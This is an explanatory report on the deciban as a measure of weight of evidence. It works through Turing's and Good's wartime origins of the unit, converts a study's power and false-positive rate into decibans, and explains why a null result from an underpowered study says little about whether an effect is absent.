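# Weight of evidence in decibans: how much a study, including one with a null result, shifts belief

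## What is weight of evidence, and what does a deciban do to a probability?

Weight of evidence measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. The usual unit is the deciban. Ten decibans in favour of a hypothesis multiply its odds by 10, and ten against divide them by 10.

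The measure applies to evidence of any kind. The statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009) promoted it for most of his career, and in *Weight of Evidence* (1985) he points out that jurors, detectives and doctors weigh evidence all the time without putting a number on it. For a scientific study, the number measures how far the result should shift belief. Suppose someone thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working, and then a trial reports no significant benefit. How far the 50% should fall depends on the trial, because a large, careful trial can end with that report and so can a trial too small to find anything. In decibans, the trial's result has a sign and a size. A positive weight favours the effect, a negative weight favours its absence, and a weight near zero should leave the belief roughly unchanged.

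### Odds and Bayes' rule

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. If the two hypotheses cover every possibility, a probability of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4, 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. Conversely, odds of O correspond to a probability of O/(1 + O).

Write H1 for the hypothesis that there is an effect of some stated size, H0 for the hypothesis that there is none, and E for the result of a study. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives one line for each hypothesis:

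P(H1 | E) = P(E | H1) × P(H1) / P(E)

P(H0 | E) = P(E | H0) × P(H0) / P(E)

Here P(H1 | E) means the probability of H1 once E is known. P(E), the overall probability of the result, is usually hard to work out, but it stands in both lines and cancels when the first is divided by the second:

P(H1 | E) / P(H0 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H0)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H0)]

On the left are the posterior odds, the odds after the study. The first bracket holds the prior odds and the second the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if there is an effect of the stated size, divided by its probability if there is none. Taking 10 times the base-10 logarithm of both sides turns the multiplication into an addition:

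posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

The number that multiplies the odds is called the Bayes factor, and the weight of evidence is its logarithm. When both hypotheses are exact, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. When one of them covers a range of possible effects, the Bayes factor is an average of the likelihood ratios over that range.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, reaches the same rule by counting cases. (Alan Turing wrote the paper during the Second World War, the British government released it in 2012, and the typeset edition is from 2015.) His example uses figures he calls "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate": one man in five dies of heart failure, two-thirds of those men die in bed, and a quarter of the men who die of other causes die in bed. Out of 60 dead men, 12 died of heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 died of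 something else, 12 of them in bed. Among the men who died in bed, the odds on heart failure are therefore 8 to 12, or 2/3. The rule gives the same answer, because prior odds of 1/4 times a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3 equal 2/3.

The logarithm is useful when there are several clues, because their weights can be added. Turing supposes that the man's father also died of heart failure, which is true of 2/5 of heart-failure cases and 1/6 of the others, and that the man's bedroom was on the ground floor, which is true of 1/2 of heart-failure cases and 1/20 of the others. Dying in bed counts for 4.3 decibans in favor of heart failure, the father's death for 3.8 and the bedroom for 10, which makes 18.1 in all. Prior odds of 1/4 are about −6 decibans, so the total is about 12 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 94%.

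Adding the scores is valid only if the clues are independent under each hypothesis. Among the men with heart failure, a ground-floor bedroom must not make death in bed more likely, and the same must hold among the rest. Turing assumes this, but it can easily fail in real cases. A man too ill for the stairs sleeps on the ground floor and is also likely to die in bed, so adding the two scores partly counts the same fact twice.

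In another of Turing's examples, three intercepted messages all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th, which could be a rule of the cipher. Turing puts the prior probability of such a rule at about 1 in 5,000,000, or −67 decibans. If the letters in those places are random, a given pair appears in one message with probability 1/676 and in all three with probability 1/676³, whereas the rule makes it certain. The weight of evidence is therefore +84.9 decibans, which raises the log-odds to +17.9 decibans, or odds of about 60 to 1 that the rule exists.

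Turing then calls this argument "to some extent fallacious", because it considers only two theories, a fixed rule and pure chance. The pair might hold for that day alone, or V and G might stand for a common pair of letters such as T and H. Every weight of evidence has this limit. It compares two named hypotheses, so a large weight in favour of one does not rule out a third that nobody has thought of.

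### Units, and two confusions over words

One deciban multiplies the odds by 10^(1/10), which is 1.259, or about 5/4. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, where the unit is the bit (3.01 decibans), or base e, where it is the natural unit (Turing's "natural ban", 4.34 decibans). Good notes that decibans are convenient for mental arithmetic because factors of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are very close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans. For instance, a likelihood ratio of 40 is 4 times 10, so it is about 6 + 10 = 16 decibans.

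Decibans can measure a state of belief (the log-odds) or a change in it (the weight of evidence), and some authors use one word for both. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Testing binary hypotheses with binary data*, calls the log-odds the "evidence" for a hypothesis and measures them in decibels. John D. Cook, a mathematician who blogs about statistics, does the same, so a 50–50 toss-up is 0 decibels of evidence. Under that usage, "20 decibels of evidence" could mean either someone's current log-odds or how much a study changed them, so this report uses "weight" only for the change.

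John Maynard Keynes used "weight" differently in a 1921 treatise, to mean the total amount of evidence on a question, whichever way it points. Two studies worth +10 and −10 decibans add up to zero in Good's sense, but in Keynes's sense they have more weight than one study alone. Good thought little of Keynes's notion, but suggested that anyone who wants to use it can add up the decibans while ignoring their signs.

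### The vocabulary of significance tests

Few studies report a likelihood ratio. Most report whether their result was statistically significant, and we need to define the terms used in significance testing before we can convert such a result into decibans.

The null hypothesis is that the effect is zero, and the alternative hypothesis is that there is an effect. Researchers call a result significant when data at least as extreme would occur rarely, by convention less than 5% of the time, if the null hypothesis were true. The false-positive rate, written α, is the probability of a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of a significant result when the effect has a stated size. A null result is any result that is not significant, whether or not the null hypothesis is true.

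A smoke alarm's false-positive rate is the small probability that it goes off on a night without a fire. Its power is the probability that it goes off on a night with one, which is close to 1 for a burning sofa and much lower for a smouldering cigarette end. A silent alarm is the null result. A householder can infer from it that no sofa is burning, but can infer much less about cigarette ends.

The 5% threshold is the probability of getting a significant result if the null hypothesis is true. It does not mean that the odds against the null hypothesis are 20 to 1, a reading that Good describes as a fallacy "perpetrated by reputable scientists". Calculating a weight of evidence also requires the probability of the same result if there is an effect.

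### A loaded die

Good illustrates weight of evidence with a die that may be loaded. A fair die shows a six one time in six, and the loaded one shows it one time in three. A six is twice as probable from the loaded die as from the fair one, so it is worth 10 × log10(2) = +3.0 decibans in favour of loading. A throw that is not a six has probability 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one. The ratio is 4/5, so the weight is −0.97 decibans, or about −1.0.

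In significance-testing terms, the throw is a very small study in which loading is the effect and a six is the significant result. The false-positive rate is 1/6 and the power is 1/3. Any other face is a null result, which counts against loading about a third as much as a six counts for it. The two possible outcomes of an experiment need not have equal and opposite weights.

The weights of successive throws add up, and their order doesn't matter. After the faces 6, 2, 5, 6 and 1, two sixes at about +3.0 decibans each and three other faces at about −1.0 each give a total of +3.1. Evidence accumulates slowly in this experiment. If the die is loaded, a throw yields +0.36 decibans on average, so it takes about 28 throws to collect 10 decibans. If it is fair, the average is −0.31, and it takes about 33 throws to collect 10 decibans against loading.

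Turing found that the Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1, which provides a check on the arithmetic. With a fair die, the factor in favour of loading is 2 for a six and 4/5 for any other throw, so its average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. The average weight of evidence is below zero, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of the large factor from a six. Turing also proved that evidence measured in decibans moves belief toward the truth on average, though any single throw may move it the other way.

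Suppose next that there are two kinds of loaded die, equally common, one showing a six a third of the time and the other half the time. "The die is loaded" now covers both kinds, so the Bayes factor is the average of their likelihood ratios, not of their decibans. A six has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the first kind and 3 for the second, so the Bayes factor is 2.5 and the weight is +4.0 decibans. For any other face the ratios are 4/5 and 3/5, so the Bayes factor is 0.7 and the weight is −1.5 decibans. Both weights have changed because the claim being tested has changed, even though the die is the same.

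The weight of evidence can differ greatly from what a significance level suggests, as a longer run of throws shows. Ten sixes in twenty throws give a Bayes factor of 110 in favour of the original loading of one in three, or +20.4 decibans. A fair die gives ten or more sixes in about one run out of 1,670, a figure that Good also quotes. Taking 1,670 to 1 as the strength of the evidence would overstate it about fifteenfold. Good's general rule is that the Bayes factor is always smaller than the reciprocal of such a tail probability, so a result that just reaches the 5% level must be worth less than about 13 decibans.

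### From Banbury to the statistics journals

The deciban comes from Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine used three wheels from a set of eight, in any order, which makes 336 arrangements. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) reports that the Bombe, the machine that tested arrangements, needed about 20 minutes for each, or 112 hours for all of them. By the beginning of 1940 Turing had invented Banburismus, a paper-and-pencil method that could often identify the right-hand wheel and so cut the 336 arrangements to 42. It came into full operation in the summer of 1941, and the codebreakers dropped it in September 1943, when they had enough Bombes to do without it.

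Banburismus depended on finding pairs of messages with stretches enciphered at the same setting of the machine. The codebreakers slid one message along another and looked for places where the letters agreed. The letters of two naval messages agree in about 1 in 17 places when the settings match and about 1 in 26 when they don't, so each agreement adds 1.8 decibans in favour of "same setting" and each disagreement subtracts about 0.09. At those rates, even a full overlap of 200 letters, the longest message allowed, yields only about 4 decibans on average when the settings match. Turing therefore also scored runs of two, three or more agreeing letters, which are far more common in real language than the single-letter rates would suggest. Logarithms let the codebreakers score each comparison by adding a long column of small numbers by hand, and the factor of 10 kept those numbers easy to handle.

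According to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, the staff entered the scores on sheets printed by the tens of thousands in the town of Banbury. Turing therefore named the unit for base-10 logarithms the ban, and a tenth of it the deciban, after the decibel in acoustics. When Good joined Turing's section on 27 May 1941, people were writing scores such as 3.6. He proposed using whole numbers of half-decibans instead, because he had worked out that the rounding would lose little information. Zabell reports that the change halved the time the work took.

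Good published the idea after the war but left out its wartime origin. His book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) has a chapter on it, but credits Turing only with the suggestion to borrow bels and decibels from acoustics and electrical engineering. In 1976 Good first acknowledged publicly that he had worked at Bletchley Park. He did not explain the word "ban" until the 1979 article, where he still described Banburismus as a classified process and left out its purpose.

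The ratio and its logarithm both predate Turing. Good credits the American philosopher C. S. Peirce with using the expression "weight of evidence" in 1878 for what amounts to a special case. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the odds form of Bayes' rule in 1921. In *Further significance tests* (1936), Jeffreys notes that the ratios from successive batches of data multiply, and that a prior probability of 1/2 is a working rule, not a statement of fact.

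Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, traces likelihood ratios back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777 in Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*. He also argues that Turing never used a "real" Bayes factor, because Turing compared only exact hypotheses and so had nothing to average. Wagenmakers is clearly right about the dates, but his second claim is a little too strong. Good, who was there, recalls that most of the work compared exact hypotheses, but that averages of factors were sometimes needed and that Turing had noticed a special case of the theorem behind them.

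### Reading decibans as probabilities

A weight of d decibans multiplies the prior odds by 10^(d/10). The resulting odds, O, correspond to a probability of O/(1 + O). A prior probability of 50% means prior odds of 1, which gives the following values.

| Decibans | Factor on the odds | 50% becomes, if the weight is positive | 50% becomes, if the weight is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
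| 1 | 1.26 | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 1.58 | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 66.6% | 33.4% |
| 5 | 3.16 | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 7 | 5.01 | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 15.8 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 13 | 20.0 | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 31.6 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Online tables of this kind are worth checking against the formula. *Help describing decibans?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 92.5% for 12 decibans, which is less than its own figure for 11, and 9.9% for −10 decibans, where the correct value is 9.1%. Its introductory text equates odds of 100 to 1 with 100 decibans instead of 20. It also lists a single study with p = 0.05 at 13 decibans, which repeats the fallacy of reading p = 0.05 as odds of 20 to 1.

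The table applies only to someone who starts at 50%. The same weight of evidence shifts other starting probabilities by different amounts. The examples below show the effect of 12 decibans on five different priors.

| Prior probability | Prior log-odds | After +12 decibans | After −12 decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −20.0 | 13.8% | 0.06% |
| 10% | −9.5 | 63.8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
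| 90% | +9.5 | 99.3% | 36.2% |
| 99% | +20.0 | 99.94% | 86.2% |

A reader who began at 10% gains 54 percentage points from +12 decibans, one who began at 50% gains 44, and one who began at 1% gains 13 and still thinks the effect improbable. The largest gain goes to someone who starts near 20% and ends near 80%. The same evidence has multiplied each reader's odds by 15.8. The last column matters for null results, because a study worth −12 decibans, which is a strong result, still leaves a reader who began at 99% at 86%. That reader has made no error in reasoning, provided there was good reason for the 99%.

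The unevenness arises because the probability scale compresses large differences in odds near 0% and 100%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the log-odds form, works through the step from 11% to 10%, which takes about half a deciban. Going from 51% to 50% takes less than 0.2 decibans, and going from 2% to 1% takes 3. Reaching 0% or 100% would take an infinite amount of evidence.

*The Quick Bayes Table*, another LessWrong post, uses a textbook problem in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8.3, or a weight of +9.2 decibans. Adding this to the prior of −20.0 decibans gives −10.7, or a probability of 7.8%. (The post gives 7.9%, a small error.) A negative result has a probability of 20% with cancer and 90.4% without, so its weight is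 −6.6 decibans, and the 1% falls to 0.2%. The positive result is stronger evidence, but after either result the woman probably does not have cancer. Working out what a result means for a particular patient requires the prior as well as the test's weights.

Good suggested that a deciban is about the smallest difference in weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive, much as a decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear. In the 1979 article he allowed that the limit might be half a deciban, and said he felt the unit would one day improve the judgment of doctors and lawyers. These are conjectures. Good reports no experiment on how finely people can grade evidence, and the comparison with hearing is only an analogy. If the limit is a full deciban, nobody can feel the difference between a belief of 50% and one of 53%, which is about half a deciban, and readers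 of a study that provided that much evidence for or against a claim wouldn't notice that their minds had changed.

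## How is the weight computed from a study's false-positive rate and power?

A study's power and its false-positive rate α are the two probabilities needed to weigh a significant result. Null results take up whatever probability remains, which is 1 − power if the effect exists and 1 − α if it does not. In decibans, the weights are therefore:

weight of a significant result = 10 × log10(power / α)

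weight of a null result = 10 × log10((1 − power) / (1 − α))

These are verdict weights, which depend only on whether the result was significant. (The observed estimate carries more information, and the exact weight that it gives can be well above or below the verdict weight.)

Counting the results of 1,000 hypothetical studies gives the same answer. Each study has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and half of them test effects that exist. Those 500 studies produce 400 significant results and 100 null ones. The other 500 produce 25 significant results and 475 null ones. Among the significant results, the odds that the effect exists are 400 to 25, or 16 to 1, which is +12.0 decibans. Among the null results, the odds are 100 to 475, or about 1 to 4.75, which is −6.8 decibans.

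The table gives both weights at α = 0.05, and what they do to a prior probability of 50%.

| Power | Weight if significant | Weight if null | 50% becomes, if significant | 50% becomes, if null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | +6.0 | −0.7 | 80.0% | 45.7% |
| 50% | +10.0 | −2.8 | 90.9% | 34.5% |
| 80% | +12.0 | −6.8 | 94.1% | 17.4% |
| 90% | +12.6 | −9.8 | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 95% | +12.8 | −12.8 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

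A study with 5% power provides no evidence about whether the effect exists, because its result is significant 5% of the time either way. The other rows satisfy Turing's check that the Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. For example, at 80% power and with no effect, the factor has a 5% chance of being 16 and a 95% chance of being 0.21, so its average is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

### Why the two weights differ

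At α = 0.05 and 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, while a null result divides them by only 4.75. A result is strong evidence for one hypothesis when it would be rare under the other. By convention, researchers accept a false positive in 5% of studies where there is no effect, but they accept missing a real effect 20% of the time, so a null result is weaker evidence than a significant one. The weights become equal and opposite when the two error rates match, which at α = 0.05 happens at 95% power.

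A significant result at α = 0.05 is worth at most 13 decibans. Its likelihood ratio is power divided by α, and power cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20. A study with 80% power is already within one deciban of that limit. The weight of a null result has no such limit, because each tenfold cut in the chance of missing a real effect adds about 10 decibans of evidence against the effect. At 99% power, a null result is worth −19.8 decibans and a significant one +13.0. Raising power from 80% to 99% therefore adds about 13 decibans to the weight of a null result but less than 1 to that of a significant one.

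A stricter threshold raises the maximum weight a significant result can carry, but it makes a null result weaker evidence. Suppose a study has 80% power in a two-sided test at α = 0.05, with a normally distributed estimate. Lowering the threshold to 0.005, with nothing else changed, reduces power to about 50%. A significant result is then worth +20.0 decibans instead of +12.0, but a null result weakens from −6.8 to −3.0. Only a larger or more precise study can strengthen both kinds of result.

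### Studies as diagnostic tests

Doctors use the same arithmetic to interpret a laboratory result. Browner and Newman (1987), in *Are All Significant P Values Created Equal?*, advised readers of medical journals to treat a study as a diagnostic test of whether a hypothesis is true. A test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative.

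| Diagnostic test | Study |
|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | The effect exists |
| The patient does not have the disease | The null hypothesis is true |
| Positive result | Significant result |
| Negative result | Null result |
| Sensitivity | Power |
| Specificity | 1 − α |
| Prior probability of the disease | Prior probability of the effect |

Their version of the table uses the p-value in place of α, which is a little imprecise. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed, so it changes with every set of data. A test's specificity stays the same from patient to patient, as α does from one set of data to the next.

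Their main example is fine-needle aspiration, in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump through a thin needle. They give it a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so its weights are those of a study with 80% power at α = 0.05. For a 60-year-old woman with a single firm lump, they put the prior probability of cancer at 50%, and a positive result raises it to 94%. For a 30-year-old with several soft lumps, the prior is 1%, or −20 decibans. A positive result adds 12 decibans, which brings her to −8, a probability of only 14%. They also warn that a negative result would not rule out cancer in the older woman. By the formula, it adds −6.8 decibans, which lowers her probability to 17%.

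Research hypotheses differ in the same way. Browner and Newman compare two imaginary trials of ulcer treatments. One compares two ordinary antihistamines, and nobody has much reason to expect a difference, so a significant result would not establish that either drug works. The other compares ranitidine, which reduces stomach acid, with a placebo, and a null result would not establish that ranitidine fails. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that it works would still be 65% sure after a null result with 80% power.

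Browner and Newman also apply the analogy to studies that test many hypotheses at once. If researchers check 50 substances for a link with a disease, one or more will probably reach significance by chance, and the standard remedy is a stricter threshold for all 50. Browner and Newman object that a high uric acid reading in a patient with a swollen knee means the same however many other tests the laboratory ran on the sample. Surprise findings on a routine blood panel are usually false alarms because the diseases they suggest were already improbable. In decibans, a significant result for asbestos weighs as much as it would if the researchers had tested asbestos alone, and the other 49 substances start from lower prior log-odds. This is right as long as the researchers report all 50 results. If they publish only the most striking one, the reader learns only that the best of 50 was significant,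 which is likely even if none of the substances is linked to the disease.

Power is analogous to a diagnostic test's sensitivity, but doctors can measure sensitivity by trying the test on people known to have the disease. A study has no single power, because power depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows in advance. Browner and Newman imagine a study of the IQs of surgeons and internists with 50% power if surgeons score five points higher and 98% power if they score ten points higher. A null result from that study is worth −2.8 decibans against a five-point difference and −16.8 against a ten-point one. Every verdict weight should therefore be reported with the effect size it assumes.

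### The rejection ratio

A significant result is said to reject the null hypothesis. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, call power/α the rejection ratio and propose that researchers report it whenever they present the design of an experiment. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the odds that a rejection is correct. Someone who distrusts prior probabilities for single hypotheses can read these odds as the long-run ratio of correct to incorrect rejections, as with the 1,000 studies above. A Bayesian who knows only that the result was significant can read them as the posterior odds.

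Bayarri and colleagues argue that power still matters once a result is significant, contrary to the belief that a 5% threshold guarantees the same quality of evidence from any study that crosses it. At that threshold, the rejection ratio is 5, or 7.0 decibans, with 25% power and 16, or 12.0 decibans, with 80% power. They adopt 16 to 1 as their standard for an ordinary experiment because it follows from the usual conventions of 80% power and α = 0.05, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

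One of their cases is an experiment that Benjamin had run with two colleagues on priming, the idea that a passing reminder can change later behaviour. The hypothesis was that reminding Asian-American students of their Asian identity would make them more patient. In the experiment, 37 students answered a questionnaire about their family background, and another 34 answered one about something unrelated. All of them then chose several times between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later.

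To calculate the power, Bayarri and colleagues assumed an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the average from a review of experiments in which one word speeds up people's response to a related word. With 71 students, that gives a power of 0.19 and a rejection ratio of 0.19/0.05 = 3.8, or 5.8 decibans. A significant result would raise a reader's belief in the effect from 50% to 79%, while a null result, worth −0.7 decibans, would lower it only to 46%.

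The experiment found a significant difference with a p-value of 0.001, far below the threshold, so 5.8 decibans may not be the right weight for the data. Bayarri and colleagues prove that if there is no effect, the rejection ratio equals the average of the exact Bayes factors over all significant results. Results that barely reach significance must fall below that average, and extreme ones can lie far above it. The verdict weight is thus most useful before an experiment, or when a report gives only the verdict.

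Bayarri and colleagues also tabulate the rejection ratio for different sample sizes, assuming a difference of 0.21 standard deviations between two groups. With 20 people per group, which they describe as typical in some areas of psychology, the ratio is 3.3, or about 5 decibans. A ratio of 16, or about 12 decibans, requires 280 people per group. These figures are too pessimistic because the 0.21 comes from a survey of social psychology, where it is a correlation. A correlation of 0.21 between treatment and outcome corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. For a difference of that size, about 70 people per group are enough to reach a ratio of 16. Groups of 20 still fall well short of it, with power of about 39% and a significant result worth 8.9 decibans.

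### When the prior odds are very low

Even a perfect rejection ratio may not be enough to make an improbable effect likely. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that he took as evidence for precognition and similar phenomena. Wagenmakers and colleagues replied with an illustrative prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, or −200 decibans. Bayarri and colleagues point out that a significant result at α = 0.05 would then raise the odds to at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Nine independent significant results from studies with perfect power would supply 117 decibans and leave the log-odds at −83 decibans. The prior is extreme, and Bayarri and colleagues call such numbers highly speculative, but the limit of 13 decibans per significant result at this α does not depend on the prior.

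Geneticists have used this reasoning to set a significance threshold. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points in the genome, to find variants more common in those with the disease. Early studies of genes and disease used ordinary thresholds, and later studies confirmed few of their findings. In 2007 a British consortium calculated the threshold it needed from the prior odds. It assumed that the genome contains about a million independent regions and that perhaps ten of them hold a detectable gene for a given disease. The prior odds for any one region are then about 1 to 100,000, or −50 decibans. At α = 0.05, a significant result could add at most 13 decibans, leaving odds of 5,000 to 1 against the region holding such a gene.

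The consortium started from prior odds of 1 to 100,000 (−50 decibans) and wanted posterior odds of 10 to 1 (+10 decibans) before it would announce a discovery. A significant result therefore had to provide 60 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000. With an assumed power of 0.5, α must be 0.5/1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The consortium reported 21 associations at this threshold, and according to Bayarri and colleagues, other researchers have since replicated nearly all of them.

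The success supports the method more than the exact figures. The consortium acknowledged that its prior odds could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would put the posterior odds between 1 and 100. Most of the 21 associations also cleared the threshold by a wide margin. When the consortium computed exact Bayes factors from the data, the posterior odds ranged from 10 to 1 against for the weakest association to overwhelmingly in favour for the strongest.

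Geneticists later tightened the threshold again, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, report that analyses pooling many genome-wide studies had used the stricter threshold for a decade. If power stayed at 50%, the change would raise the weight of a significant result from 60 decibans to 70. In a study of unchanged size, though, power falls to about 34%, so the weight rises only to 68. A null result carries little weight at either threshold, −3.0 decibans with 50% power and −1.8 with 34%.

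### Valuing a study before it is run

Nobody knows in advance which verdict a study will give, but the formulas fix both possible weights and the probability of each. Multiplying each weight by its probability and adding gives the expected weight. Good recalls that Turing judged the value of Banburismus in this way. For a study with 80% power at α = 0.05, the calculation is:

if the effect exists: 0.80 × 12.0 + 0.20 × (−6.8) = +8.3 decibans

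if it does not: 0.05 × 12.0 + 0.95 × (−6.8) = −5.8 decibans

The table extends this to other levels of power. Its second column shows how many participants the study needs compared with one with 80% power, for a two-sided test on a normally distributed estimate.

| Power | Participants (80% power = 1) | Expected weight if the effect exists | Expected weight if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
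| 50% | 0.49 | +3.6 | −2.1 |
| 80% | 1.00 | +8.3 | −5.8 |
| 90% | 1.34 | +10.3 | −8.7 |
| 95% | 1.66 | +11.5 | −11.5 |

Small studies provide little evidence for the number of participants they use if readers see only their verdicts. Six studies with 20% power use almost as many participants as one study with 80% power. If the effect exists, the six verdicts together yield an average of 3.6 decibans, compared with 8.3 from the single study. If it does not, the averages are −2.4 and −5.8. Reducing data to "significant" or "not significant" discards information, and splitting the participants into six groups and reporting a verdict for each discards more.

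Readers cannot use the expected weight to predict which way a study will move their belief. Someone who starts at 50% should expect the study with 80% power to give a significant result with probability 42.5%, which would raise their belief to 94.1%, and a null result with probability 57.5%, which would lower it to 17.4%. Weighted by how likely each result is, those two beliefs still average 50%, and if they averaged more, the person should already have started higher.

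### How widely the weights scatter

When the effect exists, a study with 80% power yields +12.0 decibans four times in five and −6.8 decibans one time in five, and the negative result wrongly lowers belief in the effect. The average weight is +8.3 decibans, with a standard deviation of 7.5 decibans, nearly as large as the mean.

Turing showed that if the weights follow a normal distribution when the hypothesis is true, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their mean. Weights are roughly normal when they are sums of many small independent pieces, like the letter-by-letter scores in Banburismus. If the hypothesis is false, the weights have the same spread around a mean of equal size and opposite sign.

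Good gives a short proof in natural units. By definition, a result with weight x is e^x times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Multiplying the distribution of x when the hypothesis is true by e^(−x) therefore gives its distribution when the hypothesis is false. If the first distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the product is a normal curve with mean μ − σ² and the same variance, multiplied by the constant e^(σ²/2 − μ). Probabilities must add up to 1, so the constant must be 1 and σ² = 2μ. The mean when the hypothesis is false is then μ − 2μ = −μ. In decibans, the standard deviation is 2.95 times the square root of the mean when the hypothesis is true.

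For an experiment with an expected weight of 16 decibans (a factor of 40 on the odds), the standard deviation is about 12. Good calculates a one-in-six chance of getting more than 28 decibans (a factor above 600) and a one-in-six chance of getting less than 4 (a factor below 2.5). The weight would have the wrong sign in about 9% of repetitions, and in about one in 740 it would favour the wrong hypothesis by more than 20 decibans. Good found this disturbing for radar, where engineers derived the same result in 1954, and warned that the problem can be worse when the weights are only approximately normal.

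Turing's rule assumes that the weight is normally distributed, but it is approximately correct even for a verdict, which has only two possible weights. For the study with 80% power, the mean weight is 8.3 decibans, so the rule gives a standard deviation of 8.5 decibans. The true value is 7.5.

Jenkins (2020), in *Using evidence to make decisions*, found the same scatter when simulating a choice between two bell-like shapes, Lorentzian and Gaussian, to describe a single line in a noisy spectrum. The first set of simulated data favoured the Lorentzian shape by 335 to 1, or 25 decibans, which seemed surprisingly decisive for two curves that look so alike. Jenkins then repeated the simulation 1,000 times with fresh noise. The mean weight was about 15 decibans, and the weights ranged from less than 5 ("not worth more than a bare mention" on a widely used scale) to more than 20 ("decisive" on the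 same scale). Someone who required 20 decibans before accepting the Lorentzian shape would have accepted it less than 40% of the time when it was correct, and Turing's rule predicts 34%.

For this reason Good advises anyone designing an experiment to look at the whole distribution of possible weights as well as the mean. The right threshold for acting also depends on the stakes. In Jenkins's formula, acting as if the effect exists has a positive expected benefit when the posterior odds exceed the loss from acting wrongly divided by the gain from acting rightly. Suppose the loss is ten times the gain and the prior odds are 1 to 10. The prior log-odds are then −10 decibans and the posterior log-odds must exceed +10, so the study has to add more than 20 decibans, which no significant verdict at α = 0.05 can do, however powerful the study.

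## Why can a null result say so little about whether an effect is absent?

A null result from any study that could have detected an effect is evidence against that effect, but the evidence can be so weak that it should barely change anyone's belief. Both facts follow from the formula for the weight of a null verdict, 10 × log10((1 − power) / (1 − α)).

### Why a null verdict must favour absence

If a study's power exceeds α, a null result is less probable when the effect exists (1 − power) than when it does not (1 − α). The ratio of the first probability to the second is below 1, so its logarithm is negative. A null result is therefore evidence that the effect is absent, however small the study. As power falls towards α, the ratio rises towards 1 and the weight of this evidence shrinks to zero.

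When power is close to α, the weight of a null result is approximately −4.34 × (power − α) / (1 − α) decibans. At α = 0.05, each percentage point of power above 5% adds about 0.05 decibans against the effect, so a null result from a study with 10% power has a weight of about −0.2 decibans. A null result favors the effect only if power is below α. This can happen in a one-sided test for benefit if the drug is harmful, because a harmful drug looks significantly beneficial less often than a useless one.

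The same result follows without logarithms, because the beliefs that a study might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the belief held beforehand. Someone who starts at 50% and awaits a study with 20% power and a 5% false positive rate has a 12.5% chance of seeing a significant result, which would raise the belief by 30 points. A null result is much more likely, at 87.5%, so it has to lower the belief by only 4.3 points to keep the average at 50%.

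### What is right and wrong in the slogan

In a short note in the *British Medical Journal* titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the habit of calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference.

Altman and Bland's main example is a trial of 100 patients with bleeding from swollen veins. It compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals the vein. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients. Altman and Bland put its chance of a significant result at 5% if the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile existed. At α = 0.05, power then equals α, so a null result provides 0 decibans of evidence. (If 1,800 patients would have given the usual 80% power, the power with 100 was probably nearer 10%,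 but a null result would still provide only −0.2 decibans.) The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data do not reject at the 5% level, included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

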